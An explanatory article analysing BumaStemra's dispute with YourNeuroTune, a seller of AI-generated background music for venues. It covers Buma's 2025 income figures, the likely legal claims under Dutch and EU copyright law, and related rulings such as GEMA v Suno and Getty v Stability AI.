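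BumaStemra could have sued without the news reporting it, because a bailiff delivers the summons to the defendant and neither side has to tell the press. However, BumaStemra publicized its threat on national television, so it would probably have announced a lawsuit too.

### What BumaStemra alleges

BumaStemra makes four allegations, and the evidence for them varies considerably.

The first claim is that YourNeuroTune makes its music with Suno. According to Nieuws.nl, BumaStemra describes this as an established fact and adds that YourNeuroTune's website mentions AI models. But BumaStemra has not explained how it identified Suno. It may have used the detection software from its pilot, which was not fully reliable. It could also have found a watermark or received information from someone who knew the company.

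BumaStemra has not published a list of the tracks it checked or said which version of Suno produced them. The version matters because Suno says it trained v6, released in September, on licensed music. YourNeuroTune has neither confirmed nor denied using Suno. In the October profile by Brouwers, Jansen spoke of "models" in the plural and did not name any.

The second allegation is that Suno trained on existing songs without permission. The evidence is strong for Suno's older models, and most of it comes from Suno's admissions in court. BumaStemra has not published a list of its members' songs in the training data.

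Laan went further and said that YourNeuroTune earns money from "music that wouldn't have existed without the work of our members". This claim is hard to defend if "our members" means only BumaStemra's own members, because a model trained without any Dutch songs could probably still produce music for a spinning class. It is more plausible if the phrase includes the foreign songwriters whom BumaStemra represents through its sister societies.

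The company has answered this point only with Jansen's October statement about commercially licensed models, and it has not since said which licences Jansen meant.

The third allegation is that AI-generated music can contain recognisable elements of existing compositions. GEMA's evidence in Munich supports this for Suno, at least when users enter the original lyrics. But BumaStemra has not publicly identified any YourNeuroTune track that copies a song. It could look for one by subscribing to the service, recording the music and comparing it with BumaStemra's repertoire. If it has done this, it has not released the results. YourNeuroTune has not released the results of its own screening either.

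The fourth allegation, that YourNeuroTune urges customers to stop paying composers, is the easiest to support because it concerns the company's own marketing. The promise that customers would no longer have to pay BumaStemra was central to its sales pitch. Jansen told Brouwers that the company's main challenge was awareness, because most business owners had "never questioned their music licence".

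Reports differ on how far the company went. Nieuws.nl reports a claim that customers need not pay, while IBTimes UK writes that YourNeuroTune urged firms to cancel their licences. A gym that plays YourNeuroTune's tracks on the main floor and hits in its classes might not need to pay for the main floor, but telling it to cancel its licence would be bad advice. None of these reports quotes the company's exact wording. YourNeuroTune has never denied making the promise, and in October Jansen defended the service as a "legally clean alternative".

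### Income from venues

Darroch quotes BumaStemra as saying that music from YourNeuroTune and similar platforms is "hugely damaging to artists and composers". If many venues had already stopped paying, BumaStemra's income from them should have fallen. The figures in Buma's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) show the opposite:

| Income from | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants and bars | €15.9m | €16.9m | €17.1m | +1.4% |
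| Workspaces | €24.7m | €26.2m | €27.5m | +4.8% |
| Shops | €13.8m | €14.3m | €14.8m | +3.3% |
| Total | €54.4m | €57.4m | €59.4m | +3.4% |

Consumer prices rose by 3.3% in 2025, so income from venues barely grew after inflation. Income from restaurants and bars fell in real terms, but this could have many causes, including bankruptcies. The table does not list gyms separately, although YourNeuroTune targeted them first.

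Buma does not appear to have lost large numbers of customers either. It sent invoices to 94,344 users in 2025, up from 93,978 in 2024 and 90,867 in 2023. These totals also include broadcasters and online services, so the number of venues could have fallen slightly even as the total rose.

Buma's total income fell from €259.1 million to €254.7 million in 2025 because of declines in foreign and online income, not income from venues. Income from abroad fell by €9.5 million because tax rules and faulty data on who owns which share of a song kept Buma from invoicing all its sister societies. Online income fell partly because of the same data problem and partly because late payments had raised the 2024 figure. In the report they signed in May 2026, Buma's directors described the division that licenses businesses and hospitality as one of the organisation's "stable pillars".

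Composers may still have noticed a drop in their own income. Buma paid out €10.7 million less in 2025 than in 2024, mainly because of problems with new computer systems and foreign taxes. It also introduced a more precise way of dividing background music fees, which gave some composers unexpectedly high or low payments. It has temporarily returned to the old method for 2026 and will settle the differences. A composer whose background music income suddenly fell in 2025 can't assume AI was the reason.

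The annual report is good evidence that AI had not caused large losses by the end of 2025, but its figures do not cover 2026. A gym that paid for 2026 in January and cancelled in November would first reduce Buma's income in 2027. Buma will publish that year's figures in the spring of 2028 if it keeps to its usual schedule.

### How many venues would have to leave

BumaStemra does not appear to have published figures on how many licences venues have cancelled because of AI music or how much it expects to lose. Its annual report describes AI as a strategic risk that could force composers out of the market. But in the part on collection risk, the directors name economic downturns, bankruptcies and changes in consumer behaviour as possible causes of lower income, and do not name AI.

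Even if YourNeuroTune's customer numbers were public, they would not be enough to work out how much income composers lose. Some of its customers are abroad, and a gym in Riyadh, for example, would not have paid BumaStemra directly. Brouwers also notes that many small businesses play music from consumer subscriptions such as Spotify without a licence. If one of them switches to YourNeuroTune, composers lose no income they were receiving, but BumaStemra loses the chance to license that business later.

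Venue income for 2025 averaged about €408 for each of the 145,600 licensed locations. If the locations that left had paid this average, about 4,800 would have to leave to cancel out that year's growth in venue income, and about 14,600 to reduce the income by 10%, or €5.9 million.

The gym from the earlier example pays BumaStemra €787.96 a year, including music for classes. If 1,000 such gyms cancelled completely, Buma would lose about €788,000, or 1.3% of its income from venues. After deducting 14.5% for costs, it would have about €674,000 less for composers, publishers and its social and cultural fund. That would be €17 for each of its 39,748 members if divided equally, but the real average would be lower because part of the money goes abroad.

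Buma divides its money unequally, though. In its annual report, it attributes 95% of its income to 9% of its rights holders and 6% of its publishers. A small group would therefore bear most of the loss. Most members would lose very little in euros, but the loss could still be serious for a composer who depends on background music.

If every venue switched to music outside the repertoire, Buma would lose the full €59.4 million, or 23% of its income. Nothing published so far suggests that venues are switching on anything like that scale.

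BumaStemra's accounts also leave out non-members who compose for sellers of rights-free music. These composers are among the people AI music could hurt most, because a supplier that can generate tracks for a few cents no longer needs them. Performers and record producers could lose income too, but the accounts would not show it because Sena collects their fees.

The phrase "hugely damaging" is a prediction rather than a measured loss. BumaStemra could support it by publishing how many venues cancelled in 2026, how much they had paid and what reason they gave. The figures should separate venues that switched to AI music from those that closed or chose rights-free music by human composers.

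### Why streaming figures say little about shops

When BumaStemra expanded its detection pilot in April, it cited Deezer's figures on AI-generated uploads and fraudulent streams. Those figures are a poor guide to music use in shops and gyms.

Upload counts don't measure how much music people hear, because someone can upload 1,000 tracks to Deezer and have no listeners. A background music supplier has little use for tracks that nobody plays, and a few hundred may be enough to play in a gym all day.

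Streaming services typically divide much of their revenue according to the number of plays, so a fraudster can upload AI-generated tracks, have software play them repeatedly and collect money that would otherwise go to real musicians. Deezer tries to prevent this by excluding fraudulent streams from royalty payments. A café pays a flat fee, so nobody can earn more by having a track played there 10,000 times.

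If a café with a licence adds some AI-generated tracks to its playlist, it still pays the full fee, and BumaStemra pays no royalties for the parts that a machine composed. Composers as a group lose the café's money only if it cancels the licence. On a streaming service, by contrast, AI-generated tracks can gradually reduce musicians' income while every subscriber keeps paying.

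## The questions a Dutch court would face

BumaStemra has not said what it would claim against YourNeuroTune, and no summons has become public. It could argue that particular tracks reproduce protected songs, that selling any output of an unlawfully trained model infringes copyright, that the company unlawfully profits from Suno's infringement, or that its advertising misleads venues. Dutch law has established rules on copied songs and misleading advertising. But as Boles notes, no Dutch court has tested whether a company that resells a model's output is liable for how someone else trained the model.

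### A track that copies a protected melody

In the statutory wording that Visser quotes, Dutch copyright extends beyond exact copies to a whole or partial adaptation or imitation in a changed form, unless the result is a new, original work. A supplier therefore can't escape a claim by moving a melody to another key or putting a dance beat under it.

In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice set out the test for infringement in *Mio* and *konektra*, two disputes over furniture. A court has to ask whether the creative elements of the protected work are recognisable in the later one. A similar overall impression is not enough. BumaStemra would have to show that the song belongs to its repertoire, that the copied part is original, and that YourNeuroTune supplied a track in which people can recognise that part.

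Copyright does not forbid independently writing the same melody, so the court also has to decide whether the track derives from the song. Visser expects that when the similarity is too great, Dutch law will probably require the defendant to prove that the track does not derive from the song. He wonders whether anyone using a generative model could prove this. Suno has admitted training on tens of millions of recordings, and a customer without access to that dataset could hardly prove that a particular song was missing from it.

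YourNeuroTune would do better to argue that the shared notes are too ordinary to protect, for example because older songs contain them too. It could also blame Suno, since the Munich court held Suno responsible for the outputs in GEMA's case. But both companies could infringe copyright with the same track, because Suno generates it and YourNeuroTune selects it, stores it on a server and sells access to it. Visser warned businesses in 2024 that if they exploit infringing output, they will face the claim for damages and then have to try to recover the money from the provider in the United States.

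Similarity screening would not prevent an injunction, because a court can prohibit even an innocent infringement. It could reduce the damages, which under EU rules normally depend on whether the infringer knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that it was infringing. Records of a careful check would help YourNeuroTune, but records showing that it released a track its own software had flagged would hurt its case.

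If BumaStemra proved that one track was a copy, a judge could order YourNeuroTune to remove it and pay compensation, and perhaps forbid further copying of BumaStemra's repertoire. The company could keep selling everything else.

### Tracks that resemble no existing song

To stop the whole catalogue, BumaStemra would need a legal argument that also covers tracks with nothing recognisable from its members' songs. It could argue that these tracks exist only because Suno copied those songs, and that if the court allowed them, developers could train unlawfully abroad and earn money in the Netherlands through resellers. The Munich court's finding that a model can contain unlawful copies gives this argument some support, because YourNeuroTune would be selling the product of an infringing tool.

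However, copyright does not cover everything people make with the help of an infringing copy. A student who learns harmony from pirated scores does not infringe copyright by later writing an original song. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about an image generator, the English High Court similarly held that using infringing copies to create something does not make the result an infringing copy, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *UK first copyright vs AI decision* (2025).

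Lawmakers have written broader rules for other rights. A patent on a manufacturing process also covers products made directly by that process. The EU's trade secrets directive covers goods that significantly benefit from an unlawfully obtained secret, if the seller knew or should have known that it was obtained unlawfully. The Dutch Copyright Act has no such provision for works made with infringing copies. A judge would need a good reason to create one, especially since it could affect every business that uses text or images from a disputed model.

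Even if a court accepted the theory, BumaStemra would have to prove that the training was unlawful. American law governs Suno's training, so a Dutch judge might have to decide whether the copying was fair use before any American court had ruled on that question for Suno. BumaStemra would also have to show which version of Suno produced the tracks.

This claim would achieve the most for BumaStemra, but it has the weakest basis in existing law.

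### Profiting from Suno's infringement

Under Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, a company can act unlawfully without infringing copyright itself, for example by breaching unwritten standards of proper behaviour. BumaStemra would have to show such a breach, fault, and a causal link to its loss. Hugenholtz notes that EU law leaves this kind of liability largely to national law, apart from its protections for online intermediaries, so a Dutch court would have to work out the standard from Dutch cases.

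Under those cases, profiting from someone else's wrongdoing is unlawful only if something more makes it improper, such as knowing about the infringement and building a business on it. In 2006 the Amsterdam court of appeal ruled against the operator of zoekmp3.nl, a search engine for MP3 files. The operator did not host the songs, but it systematically made money from links to unauthorised copies. Buma and Stemra had lost against the provider of Kazaa, a file-sharing program, in 2003, when the Dutch Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the provider was not liable for its users' copying.

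BumaStemra could also cite the Arnhem café case, in which the owner acted unlawfully by continuing to use an unlicensed music computer after warnings. YourNeuroTune kept selling after the ultimatum, and it supplies music commercially, while the café owner was only a customer. But visitors to the café heard existing songs, and users of zoekmp3.nl downloaded them, whereas a gym that plays YourNeuroTune's original output may never play a protected composition. BumaStemra would be asking the court to apply rulings about access to infringing copies to products made with the help of such copies.

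The parties would also argue about what YourNeuroTune knew. YourNeuroTune could say that Suno sold it commercial rights, that Warner and BMG do business with Suno, and that the German judgment against Suno is not final. It could argue that a small customer does not have to resolve a legal question on which courts disagree. BumaStemra could answer that Suno's admissions about its training data are public, and that Jansen's statement about using commercially licensed models shows that YourNeuroTune understood why licences mattered.

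Both arguments depend on when YourNeuroTune generated its tracks. Its trust in Suno's licences is easier to defend for tracks made with v6 than for tracks from 2025.

The EU's AI Act would not help BumaStemra much, because the Act's copyright duty applies to model developers and YourNeuroTune appears to be only a customer of one.

### Misleading advertising about royalties

BumaStemra could avoid the dispute about training by suing over YourNeuroTune's promise that venues need not pay. Article 6:194 of the Civil Code prohibits businesses from making misleading public statements about their goods or services, including to other businesses. If BumaStemra challenged a factual claim, YourNeuroTune would have to prove it under Article 6:195, unless the court considered that unreasonable.

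The exact wording would matter. These are possible versions of the promise:

| Possible claim | When it would be accurate |
|---|---|
| "You owe BumaStemra nothing for our tracks" | No track contains a composition, or a protected part of one, from the repertoire |
| "Our tracks are free of copyright" | Nobody made enough creative choices to become an author, and no track contains part of a protected song |
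| "You no longer pay any music fees" | The venue plays nothing else that requires a fee, and Sena has no claim to the recordings either |
| "You can cancel your BumaStemra licence" | The venue plays no music from the repertoire at all, including on the radio or in group classes |

YourNeuroTune could defend the narrowest version of its promise fairly well. BumaStemra itself collects nothing for music composed entirely by AI, and whether Suno had permission to train does not change what a venue owes. A court could therefore find the promise accurate even if it found the training unlawful. However, YourNeuroTune would have to support the promise for its entire catalogue, and software that finds no matches does not prove there are none.

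The broader versions are riskier, because a gym owner who reads that all music fees disappear will probably not realise that the claim might not cover Sena's fees. Jansen's reference to models under commercial licence could also mislead customers if it meant only a paid Suno subscription, although a judge would have to consider how business owners would probably understand it.

BumaStemra would also need to show that the law protects it against this kind of harm. It could do so by pointing to venues that cancelled their licences because of the advertising.

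The court could prohibit the claims and order YourNeuroTune to send customers a correction. Boles expects a case about the promise to be quicker and narrower than one about the model. YourNeuroTune could keep selling the same tracks with a more careful description, but might attract fewer customers.

### Three hypothetical tracks

Suppose YourNeuroTune generated three instrumental tracks for gyms in 2025, all from a request for fast house music.

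One track contains the chorus of a hit by a BumaStemra member. The key is different and a synthesiser has replaced the singer, but listeners recognise the tune immediately. An expert finds that its melody and rhythm match the original and that no earlier song combines them in the same way. BumaStemra would probably win a copyright claim, because the creative part of the song is recognisable and YourNeuroTune would struggle to prove that Suno's model was not trained on it. The promise that gyms owe BumaStemra nothing would be false for this track.

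Another track has a steady kick drum, an off-beat bass and a common sequence of four chords. It sounds like thousands of other house tracks, and the expert finds no distinctive melody taken from any of them. The copyright claim should fail even if BumaStemra proves that Suno trained on every house track its members wrote. BumaStemra could still argue that the company unlawfully profits from the training, but a gym playing only this track would have a good case for not paying BumaStemra.

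The last track is original except for a three-second, seven-note synthesiser phrase from an existing song, which returns 24 times. YourNeuroTune could not rely on the phrase's brevity alone, because in *Infopaq* (2009) the EU's Court of Justice held that even eleven words from a newspaper article could be protected if they expressed the author's own creativity.

The expert would therefore look at the seven notes. If they run up an ordinary scale in an even rhythm, the songwriter has little to protect. Unusual leaps and an irregular rhythm would make the claim much stronger. Hearing the phrase 24 times makes it easier to recognise, but does not make a commonplace phrase original. The songwriter could object to the reused phrase even if the surrounding music is new.

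### Copyright in an AI-made track

The EU still has no ruling on how much a user of AI must contribute to count as an author, and other countries have reached different answers. The US Copyright Office refused to register several AI-generated images despite detailed prompts and careful selection, though it has registered more than 100 works in which people combined AI material with their own. In November 2023 a Beijing court recognised copyright in an image because of the user's instructions and choices.

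Visser finds both approaches defensible and expects European courts to apply the 2011 ruling on portrait photographs to AI. Under that ruling, someone who asks for "fast house music" and accepts the first result would probably not be an author, but someone who writes a melody, has the model arrange it and then rebuilds the structure in editing software might be.

If a YourNeuroTune employee is a member of Buma and makes enough creative choices for a track to be protected by copyright, the rights in it may pass to Buma under the membership contract. Gyms would then owe a fee for music that the company sold as exempt. A careful supplier would check whether anyone who writes or edits its music belongs to a collecting society.

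### The producer's right and Sena

The rights in a recording do not depend on creativity. A record producer is the person or company that first makes a recording or has it made, and the recording can be of birdsong or traffic noise. A track could therefore have a producer even if it has no composer or performer.

It is unclear whether producers' rights apply to generated music. One argument against is that these rights reward the effort and investment behind a recording, and typing a prompt requires little of either. Another is that there was no performance to record. On the other hand, the international definition of a recording includes "a representation of sounds", which fits music created inside a computer. A company that generates hundreds of tracks, selects the best and edits them also has a better claim to be a producer than someone who presses a button once.

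The producer might be Suno, because its system makes the audio file, or YourNeuroTune, because it decides to have the track made. Even if Suno is the producer, YourNeuroTune could hold the rights, because Suno's terms assign its rights in the output to paying subscribers. Suno would no longer be excluded for being American, since the Netherlands extended protection to American recordings in 2021.

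Sena would still have to show that YourNeuroTune had released the recordings commercially, which is harder if only its subscribers can hear them.

If Sena did have a claim, the gym would pay Sena, and some of the money might go to YourNeuroTune as the producer. The law divides the fee equally between performers and producers, but a track made entirely by AI has no performer, so it is uncertain whether Sena could collect the full fee or only the producer's half. A supplier's promise that its customers will owe Sena nothing therefore depends on several unresolved questions.

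### What a venue risks

A venue that plays a copied song in public can itself infringe copyright, even if it trusted the supplier. Its good faith may protect it from a larger claim for damages, but BumaStemra could still demand that it stop playing the song and pay for the use. Once BumaStemra has warned a venue about a specific track, the venue will find it much harder to argue that it acted in good faith.

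A business that cancelled its licences could later owe more than it had saved. The 400-square-metre gym would pay €1,239.13 a year for both licences with the discount. If it cancelled them, paid YourNeuroTune a hypothetical €600 and later turned out to owe both fees without the discount, it would pay €2,458.59 for the year, almost twice the cost of keeping the licences.

If one track contained a copied chorus, the gym would not necessarily owe a full year's fee. It could argue that playing a single track by accident differs from regularly using the repertoire. But BumaStemra's fees do not depend on the number of songs, and the Italian restaurant near Rotterdam had to pay for three years after inspectors heard five protected songs in one visit. The gym would need playlist records to show that its case was different.

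A gym that keeps its BumaStemra licence faces less legal risk, because the licence covers playing the repertoire in public even when a song from it appears unexpectedly in an AI-generated track. But a gym that pays for the licence has much less reason to buy rights-free music. The licence also does not cover unauthorised copies on a supplier's equipment, which was the problem in Arnhem.

Venues that want to cancel should ask the supplier to cover claims from both BumaStemra and Sena, including legal costs and fees for past years. They should also ask which generator made each track and when. A promise to cover claims is worth little, however, if the supplier is small and all its customers claim at once.

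### Preliminary relief and full proceedings

BumaStemra could start with summary proceedings, in which a judge can impose a temporary ban within weeks. It would have to show an urgent interest, which is usually easy while an alleged infringement continues. The judge can set a penalty for each day or each instance of non-compliance with the ban. Extensive expert evidence and witness hearings are rare, and a judge may refuse to decide a case that is too complicated for this procedure.

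The advertising claim and a claim over a near copy both suit summary proceedings well. For a near copy, the judge can listen to both tracks and read short expert reports. A dispute about training in the United States, the contents of a model's weights and the limits of Dutch liability is not well suited to such proceedings. BumaStemra could therefore get a quick order against a few tracks or a slogan without a ruling on whether YourNeuroTune may sell its other tracks.

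Full proceedings can take more than a year, but they allow the court to hear experts, make a final decision on liability and determine damages. If BumaStemra won a temporary copyright injunction, it would normally have to start full proceedings within a period set by the judge. Otherwise, YourNeuroTune could make the injunction lapse. YourNeuroTune could also ask a court to declare that its service is lawful, without waiting for BumaStemra to act.

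To find out which generator the company used, BumaStemra can also ask a judge for permission to have a bailiff secure evidence, such as server records and account invoices, without warning the company. It first needs reasonable grounds to suspect copyright infringement, and a judge decides separately whether it may inspect the material.

In Dutch copyright cases, the loser usually pays a reasonable share of the winner's actual legal costs, which can far exceed the standard amounts in other civil cases. For a start-up, these costs could be a bigger threat than the damages for one copied track. The rule also gives BumaStemra a reason not to add a speculative copyright claim to a strong one.

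### The weight of the Munich judgment

A Dutch court does not have to follow a German one. The German orders were made against Suno, and BumaStemra cannot enforce them against YourNeuroTune, which took no part in the case. Boles reported that, as of 26 November, the judgment was not final and Suno was considering an appeal.

Dutch judges may still find the reasoning persuasive, particularly on what counts as a copy, because Germany and the Netherlands apply the same EU rules. They could also use Suno's admissions and the comparisons of the six songs as evidence. The judgment would be less useful on American fair use, which Dutch judges would have to examine for themselves.

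GEMA's general counsel, Kai Welp, said that recent research suggests the memorised songs are "just the tip of the iceberg". Even if he is right, a Dutch court could not assume from six German test cases that a particular gym track contains a memorised song. The Munich judges also did not have to decide whether a reseller was liable.

One of GEMA's defeats might not help YourNeuroTune. The Munich court rejected GEMA's claim that Suno had made the songs available to the public, reasoning that users could not be sure of getting them from a prompt. Once a supplier has put a near copy in its catalogue, that uncertainty is gone, and the software can send the same track to every gym.

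### Like Company v Google and a Dutch referral

If the Dutch case depended on an unclear EU rule, the judge could ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to explain it. The Dutch court would still decide whether YourNeuroTune was liable. The Court of Justice explains that the national court resolves the dispute using its answer, which also binds other national courts that face a similar problem. A lower court may choose whether to refer a question, while a highest court generally has to if the answer is not already clear.

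A Dutch judge could ask the EU Court of Justice whether a memorised song in a model counts as a copy, or how far the text and data mining exception goes. A lower court could ask the Dutch Supreme Court what counts as improper profiting, since that is a matter of Dutch law. Either procedure would take too long for most summary proceedings.

The Court of Justice of the EU is already considering its first case about generative AI, *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, says Google's chatbot Gemini used its articles between June 2023 and May 2024. Gemini can search the web while answering a question and build its answer from the pages it finds. The Hungarian court asked two questions about training and two about these answers.

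Advocate General Szpunar considered the training questions hypothetical and concentrated on the chatbot's answers. He proposed that a chatbot may repeat the facts in an article but can infringe the publisher's right if it recognisably reuses so much of the wording that readers no longer need the original. The copying can also be unlawful if the article was accessed unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall.

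The publisher's right differs from a composer's copyright, so the comparison with music is imperfect, but the opinion supports looking for recognisable expression in an output. The opinion would help BumaStemra against a track that copies a chorus, but not against one that merely competes with its members' music.

Szpunar would hold a chatbot provider responsible if such use was inherent in its business model or if it had failed to take credible and effective measures against it. YourNeuroTune could argue from the second condition that its screening should count in its favour. But it does more than answer users automatically, since it chooses a track and sells it to many venues. Cornelißen notes that the opinion does not define adequate measures and suggests that comparing answers with the original text is an obvious candidate. Similarity screening does much the same for music.

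The advice on training is more favourable to YourNeuroTune. If developers may generally train on protected works unless rights holders object, BumaStemra cannot treat every model trained without a licence as unlawful. But Cornelißen reports that Szpunar excludes training data obtained from pirate sites or by circumventing technical protection. Even on his generous reading, Suno's stream-ripping from YouTube could fall outside the exception, if EU law applied to it.

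Szpunar also warned that he would "sometimes express a provisional view only" on the hypothetical questions. The judges often follow an advocate general, but they have only begun deliberating and have not set a date for the judgment. If they agree that the training questions are hypothetical, they may not answer them. A Dutch court that needed an answer would then have to refer its own case or wait for a ruling in another.

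### Getty Images v Stability AI

The British case comes closer to the problem of selling something made with unlawful copies. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in 2023 over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It then argued that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the country by supplying the finished model there.

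The High Court rejected this on 4 November 2025. According to *Practical issues flowing from Getty Images v Stability AI*, a summary by the law firm Briffa, the judge accepted that something intangible, such as software, could be an "article" under the British rules on infringing copies. But she found that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store or reproduce Getty's images. Getty won only a limited claim about its trade marks, which had appeared in some generated images.

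According to a Getty statement quoted by Press Gazette, the court held the model's provider, not the user, responsible for those trade marks because the provider controlled the training images. YourNeuroTune could cite this to argue that Suno is responsible for what its model produces. The comparison is limited because YourNeuroTune sells the tracks as its own product and the finding concerned trade marks rather than copyright.

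On 16 December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, as Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026 with Getty appeal* reports. Getty is asking the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable for infringing Getty's copyright in the UK, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, the law firm's preview of the 2026 hearing. There appear to be no reports of a decision yet.

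If the High Court's reasoning stands, it will support the view that a new track is not an infringing copy just because its maker used a model trained on protected songs. A successful appeal would be of limited help to BumaStemra, because it concerns whether the model is an infringing copy, while YourNeuroTune sells tracks. BumaStemra would still have to explain why a track that contains no protected music infringes copyright. Dutch judges also don't have to follow British rulings, which apply a statute with no direct Dutch equivalent.
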